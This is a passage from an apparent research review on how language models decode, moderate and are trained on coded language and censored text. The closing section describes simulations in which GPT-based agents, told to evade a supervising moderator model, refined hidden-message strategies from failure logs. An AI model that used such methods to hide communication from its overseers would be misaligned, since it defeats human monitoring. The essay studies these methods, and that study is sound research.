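A model with a precision of about 0.7 on CodedLang, where seven in ten of its flags are right, would probably be less precise in a moderation system. In CodedLang, 11.6 per cent of the reviews are coded, about 33 times the share in the sample that the researchers read from start to finish. Ordinary reviews contain far fewer codes for a model to find, and many more uncoded reviews that it could flag by mistake.

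GPT-5-mini's results show how much this matters. With a recall of 0.80, it found about 720 of the 900 coded reviews. With a precision of 0.69, it must have flagged about 1,043 reviews in total, so about 323 of its flags were wrong. The dataset contains 6,844 reviews without codes, which makes the false-alarm rate about 4.7 per cent. If *p* is the share of reviews that are coded, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

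precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

For *p* = 0.0035, *r* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.047, precision is about 0.056. Out of 10,000 ordinary reviews, 35 would be coded. The model would find 28 of them and wrongly flag about 470 others, so roughly one flag in 18 would be correct. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a precision of about 0.08.

The false-alarm rate implied by a given precision and recall depends heavily on the share of coded reviews in the test set. If half the reviews in CodedLang had been coded, the same precision and recall would have implied a false-alarm rate of 36 per cent and a precision below 1 per cent on ordinary reviews.

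The estimate assumes that GPT-5-mini would find the same share of codes among ordinary reviews as in the test, and make false alarms at the same rate. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the search had picked out about 1,472 of the dataset's uncoded reviews as possible codes, and these are likely to be more confusing than average. Even so, for half its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 28 of the 9,965 uncoded reviews, a rate about 17 times lower than in the test. The researchers could check the second assumption by reporting false alarms separately for the 5,391 reviews they didn't select.

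The prevalence figure is also uncertain because the sample contained only 19 coded reviews. The true share could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 per cent. Prevalence may also be much higher elsewhere. Zhao found disguised words in 15 per cent of Chinese film-summary videos, where a detector would produce far fewer false alarms for every correct flag.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged posts. A moderator who reads 500 flagged reviews to find 28 coded ones still has far less to read than one who checks all 10,000. But if a platform deleted every flagged review automatically, most of the reviews it deleted would not be coded.

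A platform can reduce false alarms by accepting a flag only when the model gives the same answer several times. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) tried this with words that have both an innocent and a dog-whistle meaning, asking models which one the writer intended. Requiring agreement across as many as five runs made GPT-4 precise enough to build a collection of likely dog whistles, but it missed more of the real ones. This trade-off suits a researcher who wants clean examples better than a moderator who wants to find every abusive post. Requiring agreement also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

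### Working out the meaning

Models can often explain a code more easily when they see how people use it. De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), tested this on two extremist forums: Incels, where users share a misogynistic ideology, and the white supremacist site Stormfront. They collected 19.4 million posts, had specialists in each group's language judge whether candidate words belonged to the group's vocabulary, and evaluated eight models on six tasks.

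Llama 3.3 70B made the same judgement best, with F1 scores of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. The Stormfront score was lower partly because only 13 per cent of the candidates were real group terms, compared with about 46 per cent for Incels, so false alarms had more effect. Incels users also build many words from the same few parts. When the researchers removed words containing the seven most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 0.71.

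The researchers then asked Llama to define terms that the specialists had confirmed. The model defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms correctly when given only the term and a description of in-group language. It got 90.3 per cent right when it also had fuller instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts containing the term. For Stormfront the best result was about 73.5 per cent, and one example post helped nearly as much as ten. GPT-4 improved similarly in Fillies and Paschke's earlier test when they gave it an example sentence for each algospeak term.

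Example posts don't help with every term. Stormfront users write KLASP for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and even many posts probably wouldn't reveal what the letters stand for. Llama invented "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" in one translation. Posts can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a meme mocking transgender people, but all ten posts the researchers supplied were about helicopters. Llama also misread parts of words, sometimes taking "-cel", from "incel", to mean "excelling".

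The studies of Chinese internet language use newer models. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on Chouxiang, a style whose name means "abstract". It grew out of a livestreaming community around 2015, partly as a way to avoid censorship, and many young people now use it for jokes. Writers mix homophones, emoji, split characters and in-jokes, often within one sentence. The number ⑧ (*bā*) can stand for *bù* ("not"), and 彳亍口巴 is 行吧 ("all right") with both characters split in two.

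The researchers asked the models to translate 1,099 such expressions into standard Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 0.494 out of 1, and got about 45 per cent completely right. GPT-5.2 scored 0.441. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the translations, so it may have favoured its own, though its marks agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 150.

Models did much better when they only had to choose the right meaning from several options. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, chose correctly for 94 of 100 expressions, compared with 82 for GPT-5.2. A multiple-choice test can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would decode a post with no suggested answers.

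*CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tested on 3,001 Chinese buzzwords. With English instructions, the models averaged an F1 of 0.83 when choosing the closest of four English equivalents. Explaining the buzzwords in their own words was harder. Human judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations 4.10 out of 5, GPT-5.5's 3.23 and Claude Opus 4.8's 3.09.

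Some of those lower marks seem to come from misunderstanding what the judges wanted. After the researchers showed GPT-5.5 two worked examples, its average on a smaller test set rose from 3.13 to 4.02. The examples covered other buzzwords, so they can't have taught it what the tested ones meant, and it probably knew more than its first answers suggested. Gemini's average rose only from 4.10 to 4.21.

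### Acting on the meaning

Wang and colleagues' examples include "4000+", which is read aloud in Mandarin as *sì qiān jiā* and sounds similar to *sǐ quán jiā*, a curse wishing death on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained this correctly and added that people often use the term to evade filters. In a separate test, however, it classified the term as not harmful, as did three of the other five models.

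With English instructions, the models' average F1 for recognising harmful terms across all 3,001 buzzwords was 0.57, ranging from 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two worked examples greatly improved GPT-5.5's explanations but hardly changed its judgements of harm.

Whether a term is harmful is less clear-cut than what it means. The researchers counted a term as harmful if people commonly use it to attack a person or group, and their human reviewers agreed substantially but not completely. The models also saw each term on its own, while a moderator would see the whole post, where "4000+" might be a curse or a count of visitors.

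Lin and colleagues prompted models to decode each expression and consider the writer's intention before judging whether it was toxic. The best model was right about 75 per cent of the time on a roughly balanced set, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The models were also worse at translating toxic expressions than harmless ones, so decoding errors may have caused some of their mistakes.

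CodedLang offers a different kind of test. The researchers asked models to guess how many stars a reviewer had given, and measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the guess and the real rating. A lower number is better. They compared the coded reviews as written with versions in which they had restored the plain meaning or hidden each coded phrase behind a placeholder:

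| Model | Plain meaning restored | Coded, as written | Code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.27 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.93 |

DeepSeek did much worse when the coded language was hidden, which suggests that it was getting useful information from it. Qwen and Llama did better without the coded language, probably because they had been interpreting it literally. A weak model can therefore do worse with a coded compliment or complaint than with that part of the text missing.

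English-language moderation software has had similar trouble. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) found that dog whistles readily got past Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity, although GPT-3 could explain some of them. A newer benchmark, DogBench (2026), uses 11,150 prompts to compare dog whistles with explicit terms. In this kind of comparison, a model that refuses an explicit request but answers the coded version has either missed the meaning or failed to act on it. Asking the model separately what the code means can show which of these happened.

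Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, compared models with people on 100 expressions used by children and young teenagers. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery. They asked about each expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes between platforms, and whether it could be harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers:

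| Group | Meaning | Change with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people aged 11 to 14 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Professional moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

Moderators and models were both far worse at recognising harm than at understanding meaning. The young people's near-perfect scores are unsurprising, given that the researchers based the correct answers on interpretations young people had approved. The tests also differed, as moderators judged realistic cases while the models saw only the expression. The models are now old, and much of the vocabulary is ordinary slang that wasn't invented to evade filters. Even so, the results show that a model can match a professional moderator and still miss most of the bullying a 12-year-old would recognise.

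Extra training on a community's own posts can help a classifier. De Kock and colleagues trained a small model, XLM-T, to fill in missing words in about nine million posts from each of two forums. They then trained it on labelled posts, mostly jihadist or far-right, to judge how urgently a post needed a response and how radical it was. They scored it with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. Training on Incels posts raised the urgency score from 0.646 to 0.681, and training on both forums raised the radicalism score from 0.564 to 0.600. The largest improvement in any version of the test was 0.052.

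The gains were modest, but they appeared even when the forum and the labelled posts came from different ideologies. The extra training may therefore have taught the model something about extremist writing in general as well as particular words. However, training on Stormfront posts alone slightly lowered the basic urgency score. Training on forum posts also helped the model detect ordinary hate speech, with Stormfront posts improving detection of anti-immigrant abuse and Incels posts improving detection of misogyny.

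### Why models fail

Missing context is the best-supported explanation for models' failures to decode a term. Llama defined fewer than half of the Incels terms correctly without context and nine in ten with it, although the fuller instructions probably account for part of the improvement. Several of the other tests gave models only a word or expression, which platform readers rarely see on its own, so the results may underestimate how well the same models would do with a whole thread.

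But context can't replace knowledge of the community. Lin and colleagues asked models which Chouxiang expression belonged in a gap in a short conversation. Three people familiar with the culture scored at least 95 per cent, while two people who weren't scored 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 56 per cent and Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 78 per cent. The comparison group was small, but the result suggests that people who don't know the culture have much the same difficulty as the models. Acronyms such as KLASP also seem to require knowledge of the community, as do buzzwords that quote a film or livestream, which produced the most errors when Wang and colleagues asked for an English equivalent.

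Training a model on some codes doesn't seem to give it this knowledge about others. Wang and colleagues trained two smaller models on 2,401 buzzwords and tested them on 600 new ones. Both became fairly good at choosing an equivalent from a list, but human judges rated their explanations below 3 out of 5. It is also hard to tell whether a model that explains a code has worked it out or remembers an explanation. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) warns that models trained on web text may already have seen the published lists of dog whistles that researchers use to test them.

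Models may also be bad at reasoning about sound, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the study by Wang and colleagues, explanations of homophonic puns received the lowest average mark, 3.32 out of 5. But explanations of buzzwords based on irony, metaphor and similar devices averaged 3.34, and most of those buzzwords don't depend on sound. Lin and colleagues found that models could barely tell whether an expression contained a homophone, a visual trick or a symbol used for its meaning. The best model averaged 56 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Models that recognised the homophones also translated them better, though familiarity with the expressions could explain both. In the same study, visual disguises were the hardest to decode.

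CodedLang tried to measure the effect of sound directly by writing each code and its plain meaning in pinyin, with numbers for the tones, and counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. Turning *ke3 yi3* ("can") into *kuo4 yi3* takes two replacements and one insertion. That is three changes to seven characters, including the space, or an error rate of about 0.43. GPT-5-mini tended to predict star ratings less accurately for types of code with higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the calculation compared only five types, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. Nonsense homophones were the closest to the original sound, yet GPT-5-mini predicted ratings less accurately for them than for homophones that formed real phrases.

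A better experiment would use newly invented homophones, which no model could have memorised, and vary how closely they sound like the original. CodedLang cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that models often rely on remembered patterns when they restore Chinese homophones. If that is right, models should do well on *huīcháng*, a common joke spelling of *fēicháng*, "very", and badly on an equally close substitute that nobody has used before.

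None of these explanations covers "4000+", where GPT-5.5 recognized the term and its sound but still classified it as harmless. Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. De Kock and colleagues found that Llama occasionally declined to define a hateful term, mostly when they didn't mention in the prompt that the question was for research. A model may therefore refuse to define a term it can interpret, or explain a term's meaning without taking it into account when judging a post.

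The newest models in these studies are the six that Wang and colleagues tested. De Kock and colleagues published their study at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, but the models in their 2025 preprint date from 2024 or earlier. A search found no coded-language test of a model released in the second half of 2026, though such tests may exist. Newer models were probably trained on more explanations of established codes, so they may score higher than the older models did. They are less certain to judge those codes correctly, because in the most recent tests, the ability to explain a term well did not guarantee the ability to recognise its harm.

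## What moderation and filtering leave in the training data

A language model can learn a word, coded or plain, only from text in its training data. Language from social media can be changed or lost at several points before it gets there. The platform may remove a post, or the writer may expect removal and disguise a word or say nothing. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may miss a post because it is behind a login or because the words are spoken in a video. The developer then filters what the crawler collected.

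A blocklist at this last stage can favour coded wording. In an invented example, ten people each publish a web page about a clinic, seven using the word "sex" and three using "seggs". The platform removes two of the seven, and the developer's blocklist, which contains "sex", removes the other five. Only the three pages that use "seggs" remain in the training data.

| Stage | Pages with "The clinic answers questions about sex" | Pages with "The clinic answers questions about seggs" |
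|---|---|---|
| Published | 7 | 3 |
| After the platform's moderation | 5 | 3 |
| After the developer's blocklist | 0 | 3 |

Suppose that three of ten pages write "seggs" and the other seven write "sex". A blocklist containing "sex" drops the seven, so the coded wording rises from 30 to 100 per cent of the pages, although nobody has written any more of it. The blocklist would also drop a page explaining that "seggs" means "sex". Filtering thus removes the pages that explain the code most directly, and the model has to infer the meaning from context.

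### The C4 blocklist

The developers of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, built it from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter.

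The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8 per cent, but it removed 21 per cent of the tokens. Based on those totals, removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430. The blocklist probably removed long pages more often because one listed word anywhere on a page was enough to exclude it.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into groups by topic and found that largely sexual groups accounted for only 31 per cent. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they examined, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They read a sample of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

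They also used a program trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. But most of the shortage of African American English in C4 existed before the developers applied the blocklist. Only 0.07 per cent of C4's pages fell into that category, and restoring the removed pages would raise the share to only about 0.1 per cent. The program may also misclassify web pages, since it was trained on tweets.

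C4 is good evidence that a blocklist removes plain wording, but weak evidence that it leaves a surplus of coded wording. The snapshot predates the spread of "unalive" on TikTok. C4's other rules also discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and lines without closing punctuation, which would have removed most video captions, coded or not. Researchers could test for a surplus by applying the same rules to a recent snapshot and counting "sex" and "seggs" before and after.

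### Filters since C4

Dodge and colleagues advised developers against using word blocklists to filter web text, and several later open datasets have used other methods, such as filtering by web address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a dataset whose adult-content filter uses a list of about 3.7 million entries, taken from a collection that schools use to control internet access. The collection includes some social networks. Such a filter treats plain and coded posts on a listed site alike.

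Developers also use classifiers that score a whole page for quality or harmful content, and these could reverse the result of the clinic example. A classifier might discard the "seggs" pages, either because it detects that they are about sex or because it scores the odd spelling as poor writing, and keep a well-written page in plain language.

Filtering remained a normal part of pretraining in 2026, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods. It warns that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other models trained on it without the developers of those models knowing. The leading companies don't publish their training data or the details of their filters, so outsiders can't tell whether coded wording is more or less common in current models' training data than in what people write.

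### Learning from a censored encyclopedia

Researchers can study the effects of state censorship more directly, because Chinese has both a censored and an uncensored online encyclopedia. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publication and requires editors to register under their real names. On sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement" for *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the site returned an error. Chinese-language Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, but China blocks it. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training data.

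They compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Other researchers had already trained one set on each encyclopedia using the same method. For a word such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated:

association = average cos(word, positive words) − average cos(word, negative words)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two words. It is higher for words that appear in similar contexts. Yang and Roberts averaged this association over a group of related words, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baidu Baike average, and divided the result by the standard deviation. A negative result means that the subject has less favourable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

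They used two sets of positive and negative words. One came from themes in Communist Party propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other came from a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words.

| Subject | Difference using propaganda themes | Difference using general words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
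| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Only democracy and the party differ clearly in the same direction on both measures. Baidu Baike associates freedom and collective action with disorder, but not with unfavourable words in general. The contradictory result for denounced people may come from a lack of text about them. Yang and Roberts found that two-thirds of the 18 people they examined had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller.

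They then tested whether these associations affected a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines but different embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The best type of program scored 82.8 per cent with Baidu Baike and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia. But the programs made different errors, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped people in Hong Kong could have the same democracy as people in Taiwan. The human labellers called it positive, as did the simplest program with Wikipedia, but with Baidu Baike that program called it negative. Across all headlines about freedom, Baidu Baike lowered the simplest program's average rating by 0.13, but the best program's by only 0.04.

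Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Their embeddings also gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a modern language model represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it. The results show how censored text can affect a program, but not how large the effect is in today's models.

### State text in today's models

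Censorship removes critical text, and governments also add text of their own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls, with government-scripted newspaper articles and articles from a party study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared substantial wording with these sources. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

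Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model, extra pretraining on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a smaller effect, so the topics alone don't explain the change. But Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, and the researchers added these articles at the end of pretraining. A commercial model trained on them among trillions of other tokens may change less.

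The pattern appears in commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but showed no preference on questions that weren't about China. The difference persisted in larger models. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers report that the result also held for the newest models available at publication.

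Translation could explain some differences between models' answers in Chinese and English. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, largely avoided this problem by comparing Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with Traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. The same question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts but draw on different training text. The researchers asked seven American models about censored keywords, dissidents and other sensitive subjects, with ordinary nouns as a control.

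When researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their language, religion and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When they asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the government of genocide. All seven models showed some evidence of this bias, but only GPT-4o showed it on all four of the study's measures when prompted in Chinese.

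In total, the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), which doesn't fit a simple account of censored data. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, so the refusals are weaker evidence than the answers. The Uyghur example also shows that a model may have information but leave it out when asked in another script.

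### Refusals added after pretraining

A model may fail to answer a question because its training data lacked the information or because its developer trained it not to answer. Researchers can tell these causes apart by comparing two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for others to run. DeepSeek used its general model, V3, to make R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. If R1 censors its answer to a question that V3 answers, the cause is unlikely to be a gap in V3's training data.

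In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts on Chinese politics that DeepSeek's R1 censored, excluding any that three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement of the government's position. DeepSeek's V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of the same prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs censored 0.3 per cent or less. These models were built on other companies' models, so they provide weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own pretraining data.

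The researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the contrast with V3. They partly addressed this by writing 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. When they translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese but only 61 per cent in Farsi. Missing information probably doesn't explain that difference, since Farsi sources presumably contain less about Chinese politics than Chinese sources do.

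Developers can produce this behaviour with very little later training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for another model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores changed little.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles. Only 12 topics produced an error or a blank reply. Outright refusal was much rarer than in Naseh and colleagues' study, which is unsurprising because that study kept only prompts that R1 had censored. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as suppression between the reasoning and the answer. That may be right, but the question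 also contained those words, so repeating them doesn't show that R1 had learned anything about the subject.

Comparisons between companies also suggest that training after the data stage contributes to refusals. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to nine models. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent and Baichuan, another Chinese model, 60 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. All the models they could compare refused more often in Chinese than in English, which censored data could partly explain. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, and the gap between models narrowed on less sensitive questions.

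Chinese regulation requires companies to make sure their training data is lawful and to pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the internet regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for crawling the web. Future Chinese models may therefore have larger gaps in knowledge than the ones researchers have tested.

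False answers are harder to interpret than refusals. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The model may never have learned who he was, or its developer may have trained it to avoid him. Asking repeatedly can help show which, because a model that gives specific, correct details even occasionally has probably learned them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly.

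### Where a gap in knowledge is plausible

In January 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* asked whether censored text would hold Chinese models back or whether they would, in effect, learn most of what they know from English. V3's answers to thousands of sensitive questions in English support the second possibility. They are also evidence against Dash's worry that models will know little about subjects such as genocide because social media users avoid the word.

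Much of the text that language models learn from was never on social media. Dodge and colleagues report that books made up 16 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and English Wikipedia another 3 per cent. Patents, Wikipedia and news sites were among the largest sources in C4.

Blocklists make gaps in the training data more likely for subjects that people mostly discuss within their own communities, such as sex and abuse. Platforms may remove the posts, and a blocklist may then remove blogs and advice pages on the same subjects. A model would still learn the facts about contraception from medical sources, but perhaps not the words a teenager uses to ask about it. None of these studies measured whether current models lack such knowledge.

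Training data probably also contains little about lesser-known dissidents. Books and foreign news reports cover Liu Xiaobo, but a local activist may appear in only a few Chinese posts. If censors delete those posts before a crawler collects them, a model can learn from them only if someone saved a copy, as China Digital Times does with some censored articles.

Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages that are rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. They tested 37 countries that met the second condition, asking models about each country's government in English and in the local language. The less free the press, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be relative to the English ones. This is a correlation, and it concerns favourable answers rather than missing facts. But it suggests that gaps are more likely in Turkmen, for example,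 than in Chinese, which has large uncensored sources in Taiwan and elsewhere.

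## Whether models learn to evade from coded text

Models can explain many codes, so plenty of coded text, or text about codes, must get past moderation and filtering. Whether training on this text makes models more likely to disguise their own words is an open question. A search found no experiment in which researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without coded text and then measured evasion. In the closest studies, researchers either told models to get a message past a censor, added other kinds of unwanted text to the training data, or filtered text out of it.

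### What would count as evidence

A model has learned a code if it can explain the code, or respond to a coded post as it would to a plainly worded one. Nobody knows how much current models learned about codes from coded posts and how much from articles that explain them. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* tested whether GPT-3 could give the hidden meanings of 340 dog whistles, using 12 different prompts. It answered correctly 56.0 per cent of the time for terms from formal political speech and 29.4 per cent for terms from the internet. Journalists and academics have explained the political terms at length, so GPT-3 may have learned them from explanations. But those terms are also older and probably more common in its training data. The paper suggests controlling whether the training data contains explanations, to find out if a model can learn a hidden meaning from use alone.

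The wording of the prompt mattered even more. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5 per cent of its answers when the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor hinted at a secret, and in 54.3 per cent when the prompt did both. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a code.

A model can evade moderation if it can make a new disguise that readers understand and a detector misses. Scrambling every letter would get a message past most filters, but most readers wouldn't understand it. A good test would use words that people don't already disguise, because a model that offers "unalive" for "kill" may only be repeating what it has read.

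A disposition to evade is the hardest of the three to show. A model that writes "unalive" in a TikTok caption may just be imitating other captions. Stronger evidence would be a model that, without being asked to hide anything, uses codes more often when it has reason to think a filter will check its text.

### Models told to talk past a censor

The evidence on whether models can learn to evade moderation comes from simulations. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, agents run by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tried to pass on information while a supervising agent tried to stop them. The supervisor checked each conversation for forbidden keywords, then used GPT-3.5 to judge whether it broke the rule. When it found a violation, it explained what had given the agents away. The agents logged these failures and used the log to revise their plans before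 the next round. The researchers never retrained the models, so any improvement came from the log.

In one scenario, two agents had to tell each other the numbers 58 and 32 without discussing numbers. In another, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal sale of a parrot, a lizard or a cat. In a third, four agents debated the release of treated nuclear wastewater on a forum and had to get ten replies past a supervisor that deleted posts about the politics of pollution.

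| Result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers: round by which conversations lasted equally long | 17 | 7 |
| Pet sale: round from which agents reliably avoided detection | about 25 | about 10 |
| Forum: attempts needed for ten replies, first round | 102 | 27 |
| Forum: average attempts needed after ten rounds | 26.68 | 11.68 |

The agent with the number 58 described a seesaw "perfectly poised in mid-air", hinting at a number near the middle of the range. Its partner guessed 58 more accurately than it guessed its partner's number, 32, which has no such obvious image. On the forum, GPT-4 turned to metaphors, while GPT-3.5 just stopped naming the subject. Neither model made its opinions very clear there.

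Most of the same team extended the simulation a year later. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, gave each agent a pool of up to 20 written strategies for avoiding detection and another for getting the message across. The program chose among them using a score:

score = successes / uses + c × √(ln(total uses) / uses)

The first term favours strategies that have worked, the second favours rarely used ones, and *c* sets the balance between them. The model also used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and mutation, to combine pairs of strategies and write new ones in response to recent failures. This made little difference at first, but after about 35 rounds, agents that used it did better than agents that replaced all their strategies at once.

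The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each model in each scenario, with up to five exchanges per round and GPT-4o-mini as the supervisor. The pet sale returned in a modified form, and a four-digit password replaced the two numbers. If the reported totals are averages per trial, as they appear to be, the most an agent could achieve was 250 exchanges:

| Model | Password: exchanges completed | Share of maximum (%) | Pet sale: exchanges completed | Share of maximum (%) |
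|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 34 | 136.2 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 30 | 74.4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59.7 | 24 | 65.2 | 26 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 50.8 | 20 | 50.5 | 20 |

The agents improved with practice, but the supervisor still caught them often. Qwen-Turbo averaged about one exchange per round.

Cai and colleagues also measured how much information got through. If the agents completed all five exchanges, the round's score was the share of the password digits, or of details such as the pet and the meeting place, that they inferred correctly. If they didn't, the round scored zero. Accuracy stayed low for the password and was noticeably higher for the pet sale. The researchers attribute the difference to animals and places having richer associations than numbers. Guessing may also have helped, because each detail of the sale seems to have had only three possible values, while a digit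 has ten.

Forty people then rated successful GPT-4o conversations for clarity, realism and subtlety, and most of the average scores were at least 3.4 out of 5. The researchers had told them that the conversations took place under moderation, so they knew to look for a hidden meaning that a casual reader might have missed.

The agents mostly used hints and descriptions, calling a parrot a "tropical chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins". They rarely invented true code words such as "accountant". Cai and colleagues suggest this is because post-training pushes models towards conventional language, and because the training data may contain too few examples of a subculture's covert language. If the second reason is right, more coded text in pretraining would make models better at inventing codes.

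But the agents had little use for code words, because they had no private channel to agree on their meanings. Describing a parrot was the sensible choice whatever they had read in training. The models' results don't clearly support the training-data explanation either. The simulation ran in Chinese, and the researchers think Qwen-Turbo learned from more Chinese internet text than the other models, yet it evaded the supervisor least. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since Qwen-Turbo may be less capable.

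These simulations show that models could evade a weaker or similar model when told to, using general skill with language and feedback on their mistakes. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. But because every agent had instructions to evade, the results provide no evidence about whether models tend to evade without being told to.

### What happened when researchers added toxic text

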